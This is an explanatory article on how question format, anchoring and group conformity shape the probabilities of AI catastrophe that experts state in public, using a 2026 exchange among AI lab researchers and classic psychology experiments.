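# How social setting, conformity and anchoring affect the AI catastrophe probabilities that experts state aloud

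## What a spoken probability of AI catastrophe is

A p(doom) is a person's own probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe. The term is informal, and people use it for different catastrophes. AI researchers, company executives and forecasters state these probabilities in surveys, interviews, hearings and social media posts. Their answers run from practically zero to 99.99%, the figure given by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). Research on elicitation, which means any procedure for getting a person to state a belief as a number, can help interpret these answers. Psychologists and statisticians study how an answer depends on its setting: who asks, who hears, who has already answered, whether the speaker is named, and what form the answer takes.

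### The exchange of September 2026

In September 2026 these numbers reached a mass audience. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". That claim gives an outcome and a rough date but no probability. The date is loose enough that *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, had to guess that it meant 2030.

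Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend), publicly replied that Coxon was correct. He gave his own estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* dates the reply to the night of the resignation, while The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* dates it to the following day. Hubinger also called the risk from present models low, as Sky News reported, and was worried instead about AI that builds a smarter version of itself.

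Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, posted in support of Coxon. Writing in a personal capacity, he described what AI developers in general believe about extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly within a few years, but gave no number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control, also without a figure. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, then told the BBC that 10% seemed a not unreasonable estimate of the risk of extinction, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Scribner notes that Hinton had already given CNN a range of 10% to 20% in August, which suggests that he did not take the number from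 Hubinger.

Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, and Hubinger's more than 10 million. Many readers doubted that anyone in the industry could mean what the posts said. Goedecke's *They really do think AI might kill everyone* lists the explanations these readers preferred, including that the posts were a campaign for regulation or a way to push up share prices. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport took the posts as something close to a threat. Darren Jones, a former British minister, cited Hubinger in a letter calling for an international treaty.

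Some people misreported the claim. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, merged the two posts, so the headline combines Hubinger's percentage with Coxon's name and deadline. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger's sentence correctly but a few lines later restated it as a chance of destruction "by 2030".

### Subjective probability and log-odds

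The chance that a flight will crash comes from counting flights and crashes. Nobody can count extinctions caused by AI, so Hubinger's 10% has to be a different sort of number. It is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly one person expects something given what that person knows. A lottery gives it a definite meaning. Imagine a bag of 100 balls, some of them red, and two tickets for the same prize. One ticket pays if the event happens, the other if you draw a red ball. If you would be equally happy with either ticket when the bag holds ten red balls, your probability for the event is 10%. (With extinction nobody would be around to collect, so the comparison has to stay a thought experiment.)

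Shendruk calls a spoken probability of AI catastrophe "a hunch with a percent sign", and Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that it comes from judgement and prior opinion, with no data or model behind it. Hinton told CNN much the same about everyone who offers one. They are right that it is not a measurement. Events will also do little to check it, since a person at 10% and a person at 0.1% both think the world will most likely survive the decade. Still, those two people disagree about something, and they would presumably want different things done. This does not settle whether anyone should state such numbers in public.

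Percentages are an awkward scale for small probabilities. The odds of an event are p/(1−p), so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. With natural logarithms, the log-odds are 0 at 50%, −2.2 at 10%, −4.6 at 1% and −6.9 at 0.1%. On this scale, the step from 0.1% to 1% is about as long as the step from 1% to 10%. This fits the way evidence works, because an observation ten times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one multiplies the odds of danger by ten, whatever odds a person started with.

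The choice of scale matters most when somebody combines answers. Suppose one expert says 10% and another says 0.1%. The plain average is about 5%, and it would still be about 5% if the sceptic had said 0.001%, so the sceptic's exact answer hardly affects it. Averaging the log-odds instead (−2.2 and −6.9) gives about −4.6, which converts back to about 1%. If the sceptic had said 0.001%, the result would be about 0.1%. The drawback is that very small answers strongly affect the result, and an answer of exactly 0% makes the method unusable because its log-odds are minus infinity.

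### What a quoted number runs together

When a newspaper prints "10%", the figure involves at least four things: what the speaker believes, the answer the speaker gave, the question they were answering, and what the listener took the answer to mean. The answer may not match the speaker's belief or the question, and the listener may misunderstand it.

An expert's stated probability can leave their private belief unclear. Hubinger's answer of ">10%" would be true for someone who privately thinks 11% and for someone who privately thinks 60%. NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns There Is 'Non-Zero Chance' AI Could Kill Everyone* reports that Jack Clark spoke of a "non-zero chance", which excludes almost nothing. One person can also give quite different answers. MIRI, a research institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, quotes Hinton as saying that 10% within 20 years would be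 a reasonable figure if he were advising governments. It also quotes him, from a question session in April 2024, as putting the existential threat at more than 50%.

One part of the question is the outcome, which speakers define differently. Some mean the death of every human. Others mean the collapse of civilisation, deaths on a huge scale, or disempowerment, in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. Nathan Lambert concedes in the newsletter Interconnects that Hubinger was unusually clear about which outcome he meant. Lambert thinks complete extinction is too improbable to be worth discussing, but takes AI-caused disasters such as attacks on critical infrastructure seriously. If someone asked Lambert for a p(doom) without defining doom, the answer could reflect either opinion.

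The same looseness affects published lists. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction, then lists Amodei at 10–25% in a table of p(doom) values. Amodei's words cover much more than extinction, so the table overstates his claim. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* warns readers to compare its entries with caution because their definitions, time horizons and conditions vary.

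Hubinger was also talking about a period of ten years, and Coxon about three or four. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* pointed out this difference, but most of the retellings above left it out. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% chance over the ten years from September 2026 would mean about a 4.4% chance by the end of 2030. On that assumption, Shendruk's "by 2030" more than doubles the near-term risk that Hubinger's words imply. Hubinger may well think the risk is uneven across the decade, but he did not say so.

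Finally, an estimate may or may not be conditional on precautions staying as they are. Christiano expects humanity to lose control permanently "if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment". His overall probability could still be low if he also expects better alignment or no superintelligence. An expert panel run by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland specified both a period and a condition, which estimates usually omit. It asked about catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if business continued on its current path. The highest estimate, for dangerous AI capabilities, was 21.5%. This is about twice Hubinger's figure, but the two aren't comparable because catastrophic harm is a much lower bar than the death of everyone.

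Listeners can misunderstand a probability even when the speaker reports it honestly. Axios suggests that inside an AI lab, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. People outside hear it as they would hear a 10% chance of a crash from Boeing's head of safety before take-off. Gold adds that most non-technical people, including journalists, assume that a percentage from someone with "alignment" in their job title is an expert estimate, backed by the kind of evidence an epidemiologist would have.

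### Independent impressions and all-things-considered estimates

The belief itself is also ambiguous. Timothy Gowers, a mathematician, had long worried more about climate change than about AI. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) describes knowing that many very intelligent people disagreed with him and that he had thought much less about AI than about the climate. If asked for a probability, he could report his independent impression, which is what he would believe from his own evidence and reasoning, leaving aside other people's opinions. Or he could report his all-things-considered estimate, which also gives weight to those opinions.

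Both answers are honest. The all-things-considered estimate is normally the better guide for deciding what to do, since other people's opinions are evidence too. The distinction might explain Hinton's two figures, if he adjusted one of them to account for colleagues who are less worried, but a change of question or a change of mind would explain them just as well.

Averaging experts' all-things-considered estimates causes a problem. Suppose two experts, Ann and Ben, have studied different evidence. Ann's independent impression is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and Ben's is 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. Averaging the log-odds of these impressions is the same as multiplying the two odds and taking the square root, which gives 1 to 14, or 6.7%. This average gives Ann's and Ben's evidence equal weight.

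Now suppose Ben hears Ann's answer before giving his own. He respects her, so he gives her opinion the same weight as his and moves to 1 to 14. Ann has not heard Ben and stays at 1 to 4. A journalist who averages the two gets 1 to 7.5, or 11.8%. The average has nearly doubled, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. It counts Ann's evidence twice, once through her own answer and once through Ben's, so her evidence carries three quarters of the weight.

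If Ann had also heard Ben and moved in the same way, both would say 6.7% and the average would be right. But the journalist might take their exact agreement as strong confirmation, even though their evidence supports very different numbers. The average is more distorted in larger groups. If nine people in a group of ten have each moved halfway to Ann's number, her evidence makes up 55% of the group's average instead of the 10% it should.

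### The settings in which people state these numbers

How much a person has heard before stating a probability, and from whom, depends on the setting. Most of the difference between the probability they state and what they believe also depends on the setting. The table shows what usually happens in six common settings, though individual cases vary. A structured panel is a group that answers fixed questions under rules about when its members may see one another's estimates.

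| Setting | Who asks | Who hears | Who has already answered | Is the speaker named? | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous survey | Researchers, with one wording for all | The researchers; the public sees totals | Nobody the respondent can see | No | A number in a box |
| Structured panel | A facilitator, with a written question | The other members | Nobody at first, then the whole panel | Often only by a code name | A number, often with a range and reasons |
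| Closed meeting | A chair or a colleague | Colleagues and superiors | Whoever spoke earlier | Yes, within the room | A number or a phrase, often off the record |
| Interview | A journalist or host | The public | Earlier guests, whom the host may quote | Yes | A round number in conversation |
| Hearing | Legislators | Legislators, the press, the speaker's employer | Other witnesses | Yes, on the record | A prepared statement and short replies |
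| Social media | Usually nobody | Anyone | Anyone in the thread | Usually | Whatever the speaker chooses |

Hubinger's post belongs in the last row. He was answering a colleague who had just named the outcome and a deadline, although nobody had asked him for a number and The Next Web called his statement "unprompted". He posted under his own name to an enormous audience, weeks before his employer's stock market listing. Perhaps he would also have written ">10%" on an anonymous form the week before.

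The question is how much the setting affects the level and spread of these numbers. An audience or an earlier figure could push everyone's answer up or down. People who listen to one another may also give answers that are closer together than their evidence warrants, and answers will be further apart if people are answering different questions.

The September exchange cannot show how much setting affects the probability someone states. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, points out that Hubinger's figure is close to one from a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the group AI Impacts. The typical respondent there gave 5% for extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question mentioned humanity losing control of advanced AI. The similarity between the survey result and the figure in a viral post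 could still hide a large effect of setting, because the people were different, four years had passed, and the survey's outcome was broader than Hubinger's. Detecting such an effect requires studies that change the setting while keeping the question fixed.

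## Anchoring: how a number already mentioned shifts the next one

People who state a probability of AI catastrophe have often just encountered someone else's number, perhaps quoted by an interviewer or listed as an example in a questionnaire. An anchor is a number encountered before answering that pulls the answer towards it. Anchoring differs from learning because an anchor works even when it carries no information. You may have learned something if you raise your estimate after a well-informed colleague says 10%, but not if you raise it after a roulette wheel stops at 10.

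### The wheel experiment and the anchoring index

In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment with a numbered wheel rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among people who had seen 65. The wheel's number carried no real information, as Simply Psychology's *Anchoring Bias & Adjustment Heuristic* points out, so it gave the two groups no good reason to answer differently.

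The anchoring index measures the size of the effect by dividing the difference between the two groups' answers by the difference between the two anchors. Here it is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or about 0.36. An index of 0 means that people ignored the anchor, and an index of 1 means that their answers moved as far as the anchor did. If we treat each answer as a weighted average of the anchor and what the person would have said without it, the wheel's number had 36% of the weight, and the answer without an anchor would have been about 34%.

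People also anchor on numbers they produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for a quick estimate of 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and another group for the same product in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, both far below the true answer of 40,320. Presumably people multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated from there.

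For small probabilities, an index of 0.36 could mean very different shifts depending on the scale. Suppose someone who would have said 0.1% first hears 10%. Giving the anchor 36% of the weight in percentage points raises the answer to 3.7%, which is 37 times higher. Doing the same in log-odds raises it to about 0.5%, or about 5 times higher. The wheel experiment does not help to choose between the scales, because its index is nearly the same in log-odds, at 0.32.

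Some evidence on the choice of scale comes from *Anchoring in Payment*, which describes sixteen field studies, with almost 22,000 participants, in shops and other places where customers pay what they want. The distance between the high and low anchors in the ranking of what people paid predicted whether anchoring would appear much better than the gap in money, which was a poor predictor. Low anchors also influenced payments more than high ones. If probabilities behave like payments, which is very uncertain, then 0.001% and 1% are far apart as anchors whenever many people's answers fall between them, even though they differ by less than one percentage point.

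### Three explanations

Tversky and Kahneman themselves attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment. People start from the anchor and, if it seems implausible, move away in steps until they reach a value they find acceptable, so they stop at the edge of their acceptable range nearest the anchor. For the chance of human extinction, that range can be very wide. Someone who finds anything between one in a million and 10% believable will stop near 10% when starting from a higher anchor, and near one in a million when starting from a lower one.

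Another explanation is selective recall, in which considering the anchor brings to mind evidence that fits it. A person asked whether the chance of extinction is above or below 20% starts to think of ways AI could kill everyone, while the same person asked about one in a million may think of how hard it would be to reach every island and submarine. If this explanation is right, the anchor changes the belief itself, so the change should also show up in another answer format, or in what the person thinks governments should do.

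Finally, an anchor may change how people use the probability scale without changing what they believe. To someone who has just read that lightning kills one person in 300,000, "1%" sounds like a huge risk, so a person who considers extinction very unlikely will pick a smaller number to say so. If so, the small probabilities people state should shift a lot, because most people have little feel for that end of the scale, but how they rank risks and what they would do about them should hardly change.

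Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested whether people with less time stay closer to the anchor, as they should if they adjust away from it step by step. In one of their four studies, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that was either half or twice the true length. High hints raised the estimates by 1,567 km on average. People with a two-minute limit answered about twice as fast as the others, but the hints did not influence them more strongly. They also reported feeling no more time pressure than the others, which weakens the test. Across all four studies, with 898 participants, the researchers found no effect of time. They want to discard the current version of the adjustment model but still think some kind of adjustment is the most promising idea. They regard selective recall as already falsified by earlier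 work.

*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered set of experiments with 1,968 people, gives more support to adjustment. Giving people a second mental task made anchoring stronger, as one would expect if adjusting takes effort. The overall results fitted adjustment and noise better than selective recall, so selective recall looks like the weakest of the three explanations, but there is no settled account of why anchors work.

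### Professionals and large replications

Anchoring affects experts too. In their chapter *Anchoring effect*, the psychologists Birte Englich and Thomas Mussweiler report finding that sentencing demands influenced trial judges who averaged more than 15 years' experience. A prosecutor's demand might reasonably carry some information about the case, but a later experiment by Englich, Mussweiler and Fritz Strack used numbers that carried none. Legal professionals threw a pair of loaded dice before sentencing a fictional shoplifter. Those who threw a nine gave nearly eight months on average and those who threw a three gave a little over five, an anchoring index of about 0.4.

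Anchoring has also been replicated outside the laboratories that discovered it. In 2014, the Many Labs project repeated several classic psychology experiments with more than 6,000 people and found larger anchoring effects than the original studies had. The LessWrong post *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* notes that the effects were larger in standard deviations, meaning relative to how much people's answers varied, but the raw gap between the average answers was smaller than in the originals.

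In *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, Dan Schley and Evan Weingarten pooled 2,601 results and found an average effect of 0.83 standard deviations, which remained large after they corrected for journals' preference for positive findings. With an effect of that size, the typical person who saw a high anchor gives a higher answer than about 80% of those who saw a low one. But the results varied widely between studies, so the average is a poor predictor of the effect in any particular setting.

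The exceptions matter more here than the average effect. Schley and Weingarten found reduced or even null effects for random numbers, for numbers in different units from the answer, and for numbers that just happen to be nearby. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust*, a post on the Replicability-Index blog, reports the same for nearby numbers. *Anchoring in economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies of what people will pay or accept for things, found a moderate effect that was smaller than in the early reports and stronger when the anchors were not random. So although the dice and wheel experiments demonstrate anchoring most cleanly, they are a poor guide to how large the effect usually is.

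The evidence for anchoring is strongest when the anchor is a possible answer to the same question, such as a percentage that a podcast host has just suggested for a guest's p(doom). A date or a sum of money mentioned earlier in the podcast probably won't shift the guest's answer. A pause between the anchor and the question probably wouldn't weaken the effect much, since a page break there made little or no difference in the metastudy.

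### Percentages, odds and the chance of extinction

The largest shift in stated catastrophe probabilities comes from a survey of the public that accompanied the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the tournament, a 2022 contest that brought together experts and superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts). The researchers asked 912 college graduates for the same kinds of estimate as the contestants. Answering in percentages, the graduates gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause and a median 2% chance of extinction caused by AI.

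The researchers then went back to the same group with a different form. It listed ten events with known chances, including a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of extinction. The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5%, or 1 in 20, to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. The median for extinction caused by AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

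At least two things changed between the forms: the format (odds instead of percentages) and the list of examples. People were also answering for the second time, and some may have taken the new form as a hint that their first answer was off. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), one reader blamed the format, because people mostly see odds used for lotteries and other rare events. Another suspected the examples and proposed testing this by giving one group the rare events written as percentages and another group common events written as odds.

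A follow-up by the institute suggests that the examples influenced the answers. Ezra Karger, its research director, described it in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several respondents chose the lowest number that was left. Karger thinks these people may be badly calibrated, or may only be trying to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, "2%" and "1 in 30 million" could express the same vague belief, which would fit the scale explanation.

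Neither the tiny figures nor the percentages are clearly the public's real opinion. 1 in 15 million is a strangely low estimate for extinction from all causes together. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice*, puts the chance that an asteroid or comet causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in a million, and few people consider asteroids the main danger. But asking for a percentage might itself inflate the answer. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, written with the institute, notes that people tend to treat a very small probability as zero until someone asks about it, and then overweight it.

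Hearing a known probability can also make an estimate more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez how likely an American is to die of a bee or wasp sting, and Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. Karger then mentioned that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000. Rodriguez reasoned that fatal stings must be more common than fatal lightning and moved to 1 in 70,000, close to the right answer of around 1 in 50,000. Anchoring should have pulled the guess towards 1 in 300,000, but Rodriguez went well past that figure, so she was learning from it. A person can work out whether stings or lightning kill more people, but it is much harder to see how anyone could use the death rate from lightning to judge whether AI will end humanity.

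### Boxes, sliders and buttons

The way people are asked to answer can shift their estimates even without a list of examples. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes four small polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main one. The polls asked how likely very advanced AI was, if humanity develops it, to cause extinction or substantial disempowerment. Some people typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button marked with a range. The overall mean was 24% and the median 11%, but people who used the buttons gave substantially lower answers. Nathan Young, who worked on the polls, suggested that the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers more noticeable and more socially acceptable.

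Each respondent then read one of eleven arguments, including a decoy about AI making music, and gave a second estimate. In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest kept it the same. The argument from expert opinion, which told readers that experts put substantial credence, for example 5%, on human extinction, was the least effective at raising estimates. A commenter suggested that this was because most people had already given a number above 5%, so the figure pulled their estimates down. If so, the expert figures that campaigners use to alarm people may sometimes make them less alarmed.

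The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The poll split 500 people across eleven arguments, so about 45 people read each one, and AI Impacts calls it "small and scrappy". The music decoy did better than the expert argument at raising estimates, and people rated it as one of the more compelling arguments, which suggests a lot of noise. A move towards 5% also isn't necessarily anchoring, because someone who says 20% and then learns that experts say 5% can reasonably lower their estimate.

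Buttons also discard information. According to a report by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that geopolitical forecasts became less accurate when the researchers replaced numbers with verbal phrases or a few broad categories, and that the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. Jeffrey Friedman, a co-author, said that the gain from precise numbers was especially large for very rare events such as mass atrocities.

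In conversation, people create their own coarse categories by rounding. Hardly anyone says "0.03%" aloud. A speaker who believes it will probably say "basically zero" or "maybe 1%", and the second answer is about 33 times the speaker's real estimate. Karger describes a New York Times podcast on which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about AI. When the host asked whether that meant no chance of extinction, Khan said it was not zero: "Maybe like 15%." That may have been her considered view, or 15% may have come to mind because it sounded modest. Round numbers affect surveys too. When many respondents answer 5% or 10%, a few changed answers can be enough to double the median.

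AI researchers are also sensitive to format, at least when they forecast dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked some of them for the year by which an event would have, for example, a 50% chance of having happened, and others for the chance that it would happen within a fixed number of years. Both questions are about the same curve of probability over time, so the answers should match. They differed on every forecasting question in the survey, so the paper averaged the two versions. These questions were about when AI would reach certain abilities, so the result does not show how large the effect is for catastrophe probabilities.

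### Is the scale a reasonable hint?

None of this necessarily shows irrationality, since respondents may assume that whoever wrote the form knew what they were doing. If the examples run down to one in 10 million, respondents can infer that the writer thinks such answers are sensible, and a person with no firm opinion may reasonably take the hint. Much of the research on anchoring supports this explanation. In the metastudy, anchors less relevant to the answer had weaker effects, and random numbers have weak effects in the meta-analyses, which would be surprising if people simply followed any number they saw. But hint-taking does not easily explain the effect of the loaded dice, or why people follow anchors more when their minds are busy.

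Even if the objection is entirely right, the survey answers are no better as evidence about AI. The people who wrote the form did not base their examples, such as lightning and newborn presidents, on any knowledge of the chance of extinction. A respondent who takes the list as a hint is basing an estimate on the form, and a reader who sees only the median will mistake it for an opinion about AI.

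An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity in the announcement's discussion, defended the tournament's numbers differently, arguing that the wording affected the experts less because they mostly had settled views before anyone asked them, and that superforecasters are used to moving between odds and percentages. Such people probably do anchor less. In the metastudy, people who felt they knew more about a subject were less affected by anchors. But knowing about AI is a separate skill from telling 1% from 0.01%. It would also be hard to identify the people who resist anchors. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues used more than 50,000 estimates and found that researchers cannot yet measure individual susceptibility reliably.

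"Less affected" also leaves a lot of room when the public moved by nearly six orders of magnitude, as another participant in that discussion replied. The tournament's AI experts ended with a median of 3% for extinction caused by AI. If the odds form moved them by only a thousandth as much as it moved the public, it would still divide their figure by about 600, to 0.005%. (It might equally leave them at 3%.)

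Karger said in September 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the odds form on superforecasters or experts. It was running a larger experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, on questions with known answers, such as the chance of dying in a particular kind of accident. With a few hundred participants so far, some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers than others. The experiment can show which form gives the most accurate answers about accidents, but applying that result to extinction requires assuming that the same form works best there too.

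### When an interviewer quotes a figure

When an interviewer says, "Some put it at 10 to 20%, and you?", the figure can be both an anchor and evidence. A guest who has never heard it learns that some informed people are that worried, which is a reason to revise their own estimate. The strength of that reason depends on how the interviewer chose the figure. A host who picks the highest numbers because they make better radio gives the guest only weak evidence.

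Suppose a guest's own figure is 1% and the quoted number gets 36% of the weight in log-odds, as in the wheel experiment. After hearing "10 to 20%", taken as 15%, the guest says about 2.8%. If a different host had instead mentioned the tournament's median superforecaster estimate of 0.38%, the guest would say about 0.7%, roughly a quarter as much. If the guest already knew both figures, the whole difference is anchoring, perhaps mixed with a wish not to look eccentric. If the guest knew neither, some of the difference is learning, but the answer still depends on which figure the host mentioned. An expert may well give the quoted figure less than 36% of the weight, but could also give it more, because it comes from real people and the wheel's number was random.

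Learning and anchoring are hard to separate even in careful research. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* described forecasts of biological risk made around a trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. After forecasters saw the trial results and one another's forecasts, their estimates drew closer together. The trial results were evidence, and the other forecasts were both evidence and possible anchors. Because forecasters received all of this together, the narrower range cannot show how much each contributed. An interviewer could do slightly better by asking for the guest's number before quoting anyone else's, then asking again afterward. The two answers would show how far the quotation moved the guest, though not how much of that was learning.

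## Conformity: moving towards the group's answer

An interviewer who quotes a figure usually gives one number from someone who is not in the room. Colleagues around a table may give several, and they will also hear your answer. Both facts can move your answer towards theirs. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) gave the two effects the names psychologists still use. Informational influence means accepting what other people say "as evidence about reality". Normative influence means conforming to what they expect of you, for example to avoid ridicule. The two usually occur together, but a person can repeat a group's answer without believing it, or believe an opponent they do not want to please.

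According to the BCcampus textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming*, informational influence normally leads to private acceptance, a real change of opinion, while normative influence can produce public compliance, in which people change their stated answer but not their belief. An AI researcher who only complied in a meeting would return to their earlier probability on an anonymous survey. One who accepted the group's view would give the new probability in both places, so comparing the two answers would not reveal the group's influence.

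### Speaking, writing and pressing a button

Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, asked groups of male college students which of three lines matched a fourth. All but one of the students in each room were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all named the same wrong line before the remaining student answered. The 123 students who faced a unanimous group were wrong 36.8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students who judged the lines without hearing a group. About a quarter of the 123 never followed the group, and another quarter followed it on at least 8 of the 12 trials.

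Asch then had 14 other students write down their answers while the group still spoke aloud. Their error rate was 12.5%, so about two thirds of the group's effect disappeared when students no longer had to disagree out loud. When the group chose the worst line, most of the students who erred aloud chose it too, while all those who erred in writing chose the less wrong of the two incorrect lines. The remaining third of the effect was not necessarily informational, because all but one of the students who wrote their answers assumed that the experimenter would compare them with the group's. The size of the drop is also uncertain because only 14 students answered in writing.

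Deutsch and Gerard found a much smaller benefit from anonymity. They gave students 24 trials on which the group was wrong. Students who sat face to face with the others made 7.08 errors on average, while students who sat behind partitions and pressed buttons made 5.92, about a sixth fewer. But the students behind partitions believed that their answers lit up on everyone's panel, and many did not realise that those answers were anonymous. Keeping people's answers private, as Asch did, may simply protect them from group pressure better than concealing who gave each answer.

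Two other changes to the experiment had larger effects. When Deutsch and Gerard offered theatre tickets to the groups with the fewest errors, students behind partitions made an average of 12.47 errors instead of 5.92. The reward apparently reduced accuracy by making strangers into teammates, as 7 of these 15 students spontaneously mentioned feeling an obligation to the others. But students who wrote down their own answer before seeing anyone else's averaged only 1.67 errors when face to face with the group, even though they did not sign the sheet or hand it in.

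This supports asking experts for a sealed estimate, a number they record before seeing or hearing anyone else's in that session. But people who have written a number down may also defend it against good arguments. In the line experiments, participants had nothing to learn from the group, so sticking to their own answer always helped.

Later experiments have mostly confirmed Asch's result. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 people in Bern and got an error rate of 33%. Paying one Swiss franc per correct answer reduced it to 25%. An earlier meta-analysis of 44 close replications, which they cite, also found an average of 25%. Conformity was not related to intelligence or self-esteem. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* describes a 2019 Bosnian replication in which 59% of participants conformed at least once. Participants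 conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group.

### A light in a dark room

In a completely dark room, a stationary point of light seems to move. People have nothing to compare it with, so they cannot tell how far. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif used this illusion in *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception* (1935). Nineteen people each judged the distance 100 times while alone. Each settled on their own range, and their median answers ran from 0.36 to 9.62 inches.

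Other participants judged the light in groups of two or three and said their answers aloud. In one pair, the two people's median estimates were 6.81 inches apart when each worked alone. Over three joint sessions, the gap shrank to 1.50, then 0.41, then 0.34 inches. People who started in a group agreed almost at once and mostly kept to the group's figure when they later judged alone. People who had first worked alone did not converge as closely, which is another reason to use sealed estimates. Only about a quarter of the participants thought the others had influenced them.

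Authority could also move the answers. In *An Experimental Approach to the Study of Attitudes*, Sherif describes telling a person whose judgements centred on three inches that they were underestimating the distance. This tended to raise the person's judgements to around five or six inches.

Estimating the chance that AI causes a catastrophe is more like judging Sherif's light than Asch's lines. Asch's students could check their answers by looking at the lines again, whereas an expert who doubts a figure of 10% can reread the arguments but has nothing to check the number against. If the comparison is right, a group's influence on p(doom) should mostly take the form of private acceptance. People would give the group's figure even in anonymous surveys and would sincerely deny having copied it. Separate groups could also settle on quite different figures that seem normal to their own members.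 Gowers mentions that a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years "in some circles is not an extreme position", though such circles may also attract people who were already that worried.

Experiments on opinions give some support to the comparison. Franzen and Mader asked participants five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics after the others in the room had answered. The share saying yes was 38 percentage points higher on average when the group had said yes than when it had said no. For example, 72% said trade unions should have more power when the group had said yes, compared with 29% when it had said no. Franzen and Mader also describe a small experiment by Baron and colleagues in which paying participants for accuracy reduced conformity on easy tasks but increased it on hard ones. People who badly want to be right about a hard question may rely on others more.

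Ambiguous or difficult questions may not always increase conformity. Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, note that an earlier attempt to repeat Asch's experiment with a more ambiguous task had mixed results. Deutsch and Gerard predicted, but did not test, that people who find a question hard will also doubt other people's answers and so learn less from them. Sherif's participants also had no arguments to offer and no earlier opinion to defend. Many AI experts have both. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament stayed far apart even after long debate. The comparison with Sherif's participants probably fits newcomers to the subject best.

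### How far should you move?

Moving towards other people's answers is often correct. How far to move depends on how reliable they are. Suppose you and a colleague are both trying to estimate the log-odds that someone with all the available evidence would give. Each of you misses by a random error that is zero on average. Your error has variance v₁ (its average squared size) and your colleague's has variance v₂. If you move a share w of the way towards your colleague and your errors are independent, your new error has this variance:

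(1 − w)²v₁ + w²v₂

It is smallest when w = v₁/(v₁ + v₂). Precision is 1 divided by the variance, so if your precision is q₁ and your colleague's is q₂, the same rule reads:

w = q₂/(q₁ + q₂)

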